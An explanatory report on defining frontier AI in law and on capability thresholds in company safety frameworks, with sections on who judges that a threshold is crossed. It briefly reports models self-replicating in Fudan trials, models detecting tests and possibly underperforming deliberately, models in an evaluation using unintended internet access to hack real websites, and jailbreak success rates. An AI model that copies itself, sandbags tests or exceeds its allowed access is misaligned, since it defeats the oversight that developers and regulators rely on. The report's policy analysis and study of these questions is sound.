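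**Agency rules** follow a fixed procedure in the United States. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates from several agencies that the process takes from six months to more than four years. The average is 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. Economically significant rules also go through a White House review, which typically adds several months.

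These delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train when an agency starts work on a rule will take about 7×10^24 after 18 months and about 2×10^23 after three and a half years. The agency would have to guess what the threshold should be when the rule takes effect, or write a schedule of future thresholds into it.

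An agency can move faster by skipping some or all of the procedure for "good cause", for example when a delay would harm the public. One agency relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the exception in October 2023 to waive the 30-day wait for a rule on AI chip exports to China. Congress can also speed up a rule by setting a deadline or letting an agency issue an *interim final rule*, which the public comments on after publication.

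**Delegated acts** let the European Commission change non-essential parts of an EU law without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

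The Commission has been considering a change since at least the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

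**California's annual review** produces recommendations, but only the Legislature can change the threshold. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department took public comments until June 2026. The department must recommend aligning with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the state's attorney general update the definitions directly. Legislators removed that power.

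If the Legislature acted on the first report in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. At a sixfold annual improvement in efficiency, developers would by then need less than a fiftieth of the compute to match a model that was at the threshold in September 2025. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also doubts that the department can persuade legislators to make the change at all.

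As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have changed the compute threshold in any of these AI laws, including New York's amended act. US rules on AI chip exports, which an agency controls, changed in January and November 2026. Companies can revise the thresholds in their own safety frameworks without going through any of these procedures.

### What Loper Bright changed

A US agency that writes a definition has to defend it in court. For decades, under a doctrine called *Chevron deference*, federal courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now accept an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive or if Congress gave the agency the power to settle the question.

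*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small".

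The court ruled for the department in 2011. It found the statute ambiguous about motors between 1 and 3 horsepower and the department's reading reasonable, so it deferred to that reading without having to decide whether it was the best one.

Today the department could still argue that Congress implicitly let it define the term, since it could not set standards for small motors without deciding which motors were small. That argument would be less likely to succeed than the one it won with in 2011. If it failed, the judge would choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the statute better, so the manufacturers might win.

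"Frontier" is at least as vague as "small". Suppose Congress defined frontier models as "the most capable general-purpose models" and told the Commerce Department to write reporting rules for them. The department sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a developer whose model used 2×10^25 sues, arguing that dozens of models are more capable than its own. Under *Chevron*, the department would probably have won if it could show that its number was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a judge could decide that "the most capable" means only a handful of models, and the rule could not be applied to this developer.

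Congress can avoid most of this by stating in the law that the department may define "frontier model" and update the definition. The developer would then have to show that the department had exceeded that power, which is harder than offering a better reading of the phrase. President Biden's executive order had similar wording, and the FRONTIER Act has it for its compute threshold.

A law that lets an agency update a compute threshold may not let it replace compute with a test of capability. If compute became as poor a measure as MTOPS, the agency could keep changing the number but might need a new statute to change the metric.

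Congress could respond by giving the agency very broad powers, but two other doctrines make that risky. Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Deciding which AI models need a licence could be such a matter. A court might reject a new capability test even under a law that let the agency set "technical conditions". The *nondelegation doctrine* limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. By 2024 the Supreme Court had struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices wanted a stricter test. A law that named the agency's powers and gave it criteria for using them would be safer under both doctrines than a general instruction to regulate frontier AI.

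*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it does not affect the EU or directly govern how state courts read state laws. California's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves little for an agency to interpret, although a court could still have to decide which operations count.

### Fixed and movable definitions

Fixed numbers let a developer know years ahead whether a law will cover a planned model. They are also harder to challenge in court, and elected legislators have to vote on any change to them. The main drawback is that the law's coverage still changes as technology improves, without a vote or a public explanation.

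Letting officials change a definition can keep it closer to the law's purpose, but it also gives them discretion, and the people with the most to gain will try to influence how they use it. The 2002 increase in the MTOPS threshold for computers began with a letter from an industry coalition, and the government relied on the industry's own predictions. France and Germany likewise want a higher EU threshold, partly to help their own companies. Requiring an agency to publish its evidence would help, but the MTOPS case suggests that this does little unless someone can reject an inadequate justification.

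California legislators tried two designs that combined fixed and movable parts in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have adjusted to better algorithms without amendment, because it would have kept comparing new models with those from 2024. Developers and regulators could still have disagreed about which benchmarks to use and how similar the performance had to be.

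The final version dropped that test and let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027. If the agency missed the date, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force until it acted. But the bill also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, and only the Legislature could change that figure. As computing became cheaper, the fixed figure could have excluded more and more models, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

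In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to develop a national definition in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly. The definition would depend on the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, regardless of how much compute a model took to train. A single federal definition might also keep state laws from diverging.

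Congress would have to decide what legal effect CAISI's definition had. One precedent is the federal definition of "drug", which refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines, and automatically includes its later editions. Congress can link a statute to a changing standard in this way, whereas an agency's regulation has to specify one version. If Congress linked a frontier AI law to CAISI's definition, each update could change which companies had duties without another vote in Congress or a new rule. That would be faster than any present procedure, but it would give CAISI considerable power, and the plan names only the private sector for it to consult.

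The proposal also gives up the main practical advantage of compute, because CAISI could not measure a model's capabilities until the model existed. A company might therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before learning that a law covered it.

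## What is a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger precautions. The requirement takes the form "if a model can do X, precaution Y must be in place before the developer does Z." For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon (X), the developer must install filters and protect the model against theft (Y) before releasing it (Z). A promise to "add safeguards if our models become dangerous" has the same form but doesn't specify the ability, the safeguards or the deadline.

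Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks built from these rules. A framework sets out what a company will do once one of its models has a particular ability, whereas the legal definitions of frontier AI mostly determine which models and companies have duties.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure and what they are for.

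| Threshold | What it measures | Strength and weakness | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Easy to measure and forecast, but a poor guide to risk | Select models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What a model can do | Tracks risk better than compute does, and is easier to assess than risk itself | Trigger extra safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Measures what matters, but estimates are unreliable | Help decide where to set capability thresholds |

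Older industries use risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and her co-authors see several advantages in setting such limits for AI. A company that states its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. A risk limit also lets developers replace a safety measure with a better one, because it doesn't prescribe any particular measure.

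The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Developers have little historical data on AI-assisted weapons attacks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's own estimates of harm as "highly uncertain". A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when deciding whether to train or release a model.

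### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

The following example uses invented numbers. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.001 successful biological attacks a year, or one every thousand years on average. Ten groups of novices a year would try to use the model for such an attack. An attack takes four steps, and without AI a group has a 10% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The added risk is:

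added attacks per year = number of groups × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

| Effect of the model | Success rate per group | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Doubles the chance of completing one step | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Doubles it for two steps | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Doubles it for all four steps | 0.0016 | 0.015 |

A model that doubles the chance of success at one step adds exactly the permitted risk. If it doubles the chance at two steps, it adds three times that much, so the safeguards would have to stop at least two thirds of the groups from getting help. If it does so at all four steps, they would have to stop about 93%.

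The regulator can now write a capability threshold under which a developer must install safeguards of the required strength before releasing a model that doubles novices' success rate at two or more steps. Evaluators can approximate this test by having volunteers attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps, with and without the model. They don't have to estimate the probability of an attack each time.

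The threshold is only as reliable as its assumptions. If 100 groups tried each year instead of ten, doubling success at a single step would add ten times the permitted risk. If only one group tried, the model could double success at two steps and stay within the limit without safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid paying for safeguards would therefore have an incentive to choose a lower estimate of the number of groups.

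### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems in a position to commit catastrophic sabotage, and one is for AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry.

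Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, because one company's pause does not stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model. But under the current policy, Anthropic can cross a threshold without meeting the standard it considers necessary for safety across the industry.

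OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but it still applied the Critical threshold to a new model, Astra, in September.

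Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses *Critical Capability Levels*, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added *Tracked Capability Levels* in some areas for less serious but still significant risks.

The table compares the thresholds for helping people with limited skills or resources to make biological weapons. Google's threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which together with biological weapons are known as CBRN.

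| | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Actor helped | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
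| Result of the help | They make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them | They create known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Baseline | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Precaution | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" protections | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Security against theft of the model, and internal approval of a safety case before external release |

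A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use in a particular way.

### Differences behind similar words

All three thresholds concern *uplift*, the difference between what people can achieve with a model and without it. None of them gives a number for how much uplift is enough, so each company has to decide what test result counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. Two companies could reach different conclusions from the same result.

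The thresholds also cover different actors. A biologist with a doctorate and little money is not a novice under OpenAI's wording but could be a low-resourced actor under Google's. Anthropic's wording refers to deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it, so a model that helped only with production might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google's wording is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines the likelihood of an attack with its severity.

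The baseline for measuring uplift matters more each year. If a company compared its new model with the best one already on sale, it might find almost no uplift. If its competitors did the same, a series of small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any model crossing the threshold. OpenAI and Google avoid this by measuring uplift against a baseline of little or no generative AI.

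Competitors' models can still affect what happens after a model crosses a threshold. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

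The word "critical" is especially easy to misread because Google and OpenAI use it for different levels of capability. Google's Critical Capability Level for CBRN weapons is closest to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Google has no equivalent of that threshold for CBRN weapons, and its Tracked Capability Level is lower than its Critical one.

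Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The threshold's baseline is the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

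### Pause, safeguard or report

Crossing a threshold can require a company to stop work, add protections or publish information. The frameworks differ most clearly in how they treat AI that can fully automate AI research:

- **OpenAI** says it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.
- **Google DeepMind** recommends very strong security against theft of the model. It also requires internal approval of deployment safeguards before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development.
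- **Anthropic** plans security projects, detailed logging of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It will report on this work in public, with review by at least one outside expert.

When a model crosses Anthropic's sabotage threshold, the company's main obligation is disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promises to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices. Anthropic says it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but its thresholds do not require it to pause regardless of what competitors do.

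OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows how much discretion a promise to halt can leave a company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

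OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls and that the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company formally placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The delay was a setback for OpenAI, but the company did not stop all development of Astra. Under the framework, a halt has no minimum length and lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet its own Critical standard. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends partly on when it had to start treating Astra as Critical, which raises the separate question of who decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

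How strong the safeguards must be can be as unclear as the length of a pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of its misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

### Tests with and without safeguards

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear harmless in an ordinary test even though it has dangerous knowledge. If someone steals the model and undoes that training, they can use the knowledge. A capability threshold therefore needs a test of what the model can do without its safeguards, followed by a separate test of how well the safeguards work.

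Google first assesses a model's *inherent risk*, the risk the model would pose without mitigations. If the model reaches a threshold, Google adds protections and assesses the *residual risk* that remains. It also tries to give models suitable tools and enough computing power during tests, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with them.

OpenAI's figures for Astra include both kinds of test. With special access for advanced cybersecurity work, the model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a test of its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests that used *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's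 other safeguards, which include filters outside the model and account monitoring.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. A system meets it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, among other conditions. The same model could therefore be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it as an agent that helps run an AI company's research, so testing the model alone would not show whether it meets the threshold.

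### The Seoul commitments and the EU's risk tiers

Companies set these thresholds themselves, as the main international commitment on the subject allows. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler et al.). They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model or other relevant factors.

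The commitment applies the word "intolerable" to risks that a company has not adequately reduced, so the word does not set an absolute limit. Two companies could set very different thresholds and both keep the commitment. In a separate statement, governments at the summit said they intended to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets each company decide what its risk tiers are. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must define tiers for their models.

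OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the company's tiers under the code and is also its safety framework under California law. For CBRN weapons, a Tier 1 model gives minimal help beyond public information, or minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical wording of the Preparedness Framework almost exactly. The document also has three tiers each for cyberattacks and loss of control, but it describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and has no equivalent scale for it.

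The two OpenAI documents use the same capability descriptions for very different amounts of harm. The Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from a numerical risk limit, as in the worked example, the lower level of harm would probably have produced lower thresholds. The identical wording suggests that the company adapted its existing thresholds to the new rules.

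Letting companies define their own tiers makes some sense, because developers know their models well. But it means a regulator cannot conclude that one company's Tier 3 model is more dangerous than another's Tier 2 model. Outsiders may also find it hard to check how a company applies its tiers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of Google's framework, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

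### Thresholds and red lines

A *red line* is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever precautions they take. With a threshold, an activity may continue once the required precautions are in place. A rule that developers must isolate any model that can copy itself to other computers sets a threshold, while a ban on building such a model draws a red line.

People sometimes use the terms interchangeably, which can make a policy sound stricter than it is. None of the biological weapons thresholds in the three company frameworks is a red line. Even OpenAI's Critical threshold lets development resume once the company specifies adequate safeguards. A risk threshold can work as a red line if it sets a level of remaining risk that no benefit can justify, because a developer that cannot get below that level has to stop.

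Red lines can also apply to what people do with AI. A rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon prohibits a use, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at who controls the launch. A ban on models with a certain ability is harder to enforce, because a developer may discover the ability only after training the model. Preventing a violation would require an earlier warning sign, such as a lower capability threshold at which developers have to stop and test.

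## Who decides that a capability threshold has been crossed?

In most cases, the developer decides. At Anthropic, in-house experts test a model and write up the results, and colleagues comment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the company's safety framework, then makes the final decision, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The chief executive shares that decision for the broader risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore work for the company that wrote the threshold, chose the tests and wants to sell the model.

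### The Opus 4.7 episode

A dispute in spring 2026 concerned Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, applied the threshold to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

Later that month, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7. Bello (2026) reports in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that the company acknowledged the model already met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said it did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic had already accepted the biological risk of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

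On 26 May Anthropic replaced the wording.

| | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | Helps them significantly to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so the team can design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
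| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The May wording counts fewer kinds of help than the April wording, but it includes less destructive weapons. Suppose a model saves two years of work for a team that already employs a leading specialist. The April wording could cover that model if the weapon were destructive enough, but the May wording would not, because the model does not replace the specialist. Only the May wording covers a model that lets a team without a specialist build a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19.

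Anthropic described the change differently in two places. In the Opus 4.8 system card, it called the new text a clarification of what it had always intended, and said its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would work under either wording. On its policy page, it wrote that the update "revises" the threshold. The second description is more accurate, because Anthropic had conceded that a model literally met the old text.

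Under its April policy, Anthropic planned to respond if Opus 4.7 crossed the threshold by extending its existing protections to more uses of the model and sending policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. Honouring the threshold's literal wording would probably have meant extra filtering and policy work, but it would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model.

Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card two days after the rewrite. The company concluded that this model had not crossed the threshold either, mainly because it was weaker than Mythos Preview. For that reason it ran only automated tests, without trials involving human participants. It also acknowledged uncertainty about how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. That uncertainty matters directly under the April wording, but under the May wording it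 matters only if the model can replace a specialist.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that threshold tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Should developers be able to move a threshold?

In August, Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count". Committing in advance is meant to bind a company when it is in a hurry to release a model and can easily find reasons for an exception. Mowshowitz now expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it doesn't meet the threshold as written. He thinks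 Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

CeSIA, a French non-profit, found that AI companies have no common standard for dangerous capabilities. Bello quotes its conclusion that a safety floor "that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

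The argument for revising thresholds is that developers write them before they understand the danger. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had first described did not justify those safeguards, and downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. Revisions can also make a framework stricter, as in March 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

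Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, because a rule that nobody can relax has to be lenient from the start. He objects to how easily they do it, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. A company could address much of this objection by applying the old wording to any model it has already tested and using the new wording only for later ones.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a technical revision can change the test for crossing a threshold. One way AI can reach this threshold is by doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In April, the company compared the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress the company had observed before AI contributed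 much to the research.

Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some index, and without AI's help progress would now have slowed to 5. If AI keeps progress at 10, it has doubled the expected rate, which meets the April comparison. The July version would require 20 points a year. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that steady progress may simply continue at the same pace. This aim is reasonable, but the new test would miss a company whose research already depends heavily on AI if the overall pace stayed the same.

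### Two verdicts on self-replication

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line for self-replication. But Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its own tests on the same models and judged that none had crossed the line, according to Bello.

The Fudan team gave Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B software tools for operating a computer and told them to replicate themselves. A trial counted as a success if the model created a live, separate copy of itself. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. The team considered making such a copy without human help enough to cross the red line.

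Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable risk that would require a developer to suspend development or deployment. On self-replication, the laboratory placed most models below both lines. It placed a few reasoning models between them, which meant their ability to copy themselves warranted a warning but not a suspension.

The different meanings of "red line" explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because neither Llama 3.1-70B nor Qwen2.5-72B is a reasoning model, so both presumably stayed below even the yellow line. The laboratory must have given the models a harder task, required a higher success rate or provided less helpful tools.

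Each of these choices can change whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold. Copying files and starting a second program on a prepared computer is much easier than breaking into another company's server, paying for computing power and keeping the copy running after someone tries to delete it. A law that prohibited "self-replicating AI" would have to specify which of these tasks a model must complete to count as self-replicating, with what tools and in what share of attempts.

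### What the tests can miss

Even with an agreed definition, evaluators may be unable to measure the ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure called the *time horizon*. It pays human experts to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

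In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours. On the same day it added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so a few results can shift the estimate considerably. METR said the tests could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public models at the time.

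If a regulator required extra safeguards at a time horizon of four hours, METR's tests could probably show whether a model had reached it, but they could not reliably do so for a threshold of 20 hours. The method of analysis also matters more near the upper limit of what the tests can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. A 20% correction would reduce a 17-hour estimate to less than 14 hours.

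Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

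A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability, but if it fails, the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, too little time or unsuitable tools. Bello notes that OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound" on what a model can do.

The Opus 4.8 system card describes a test of whether a model could design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic believes the difference arose mainly because its automated grading program wrongly penalised Mythos Preview's reasonable approach. The company does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the same kind of error could hide an ability in a test that it does use.

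Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The International AI Safety Report, which Bello quotes, finds that this has become more common and warns that it could cause developers to miss dangerous capabilities before deployment. The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of skill, although a model could also deliberately underperform on the latter.

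### What each judge can see

An outside judge has less reason to excuse a model that crosses a threshold, but usually knows less about it.

| Judge | What it can see of an unreleased model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every version, including those without safeguards | Wants to release or use the model |
| Outside evaluator | The models and documents that the developer shares | Depends on access and has limited time |
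| EU AI Office | The developer's report, by the time of release | Relies largely on the developer's tests |
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use | Relies on the developer's assessment |

A developer with full access can still miss a problem. Mowshowitz points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

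Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning without rejecting its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it criticised several of the supporting claims, thought that misbehaviour might have gone undetected and recommended more research into whether the model recognised when it was being tested. METR sometimes tests models before release but publishes their time horizons only after the models are public, so outsiders get no warning from its public list about a model that a company has not released.

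Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to cross the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to assess the company's conclusions. Anthropic's own judgment can therefore determine whether an outside review is required. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so for the August 2026 report.

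When a review does happen, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything in the report, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

The August report described "Model 2", an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that the company did not plan to release. Outsiders learned about it because Anthropic chose to cover internal models in its framework. A company with weaker disclosure rules could have kept such a model secret from everyone except, in some cases, a regulator.

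Regulators mostly start from what developers tell them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws in the United States and elsewhere commonly require developers to identify dangerous capabilities in their own models. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model before or at release, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model and evaluate it independently. China's 2023 rules on generative AI excluded unreleased systems, although an earlier draft covered them.

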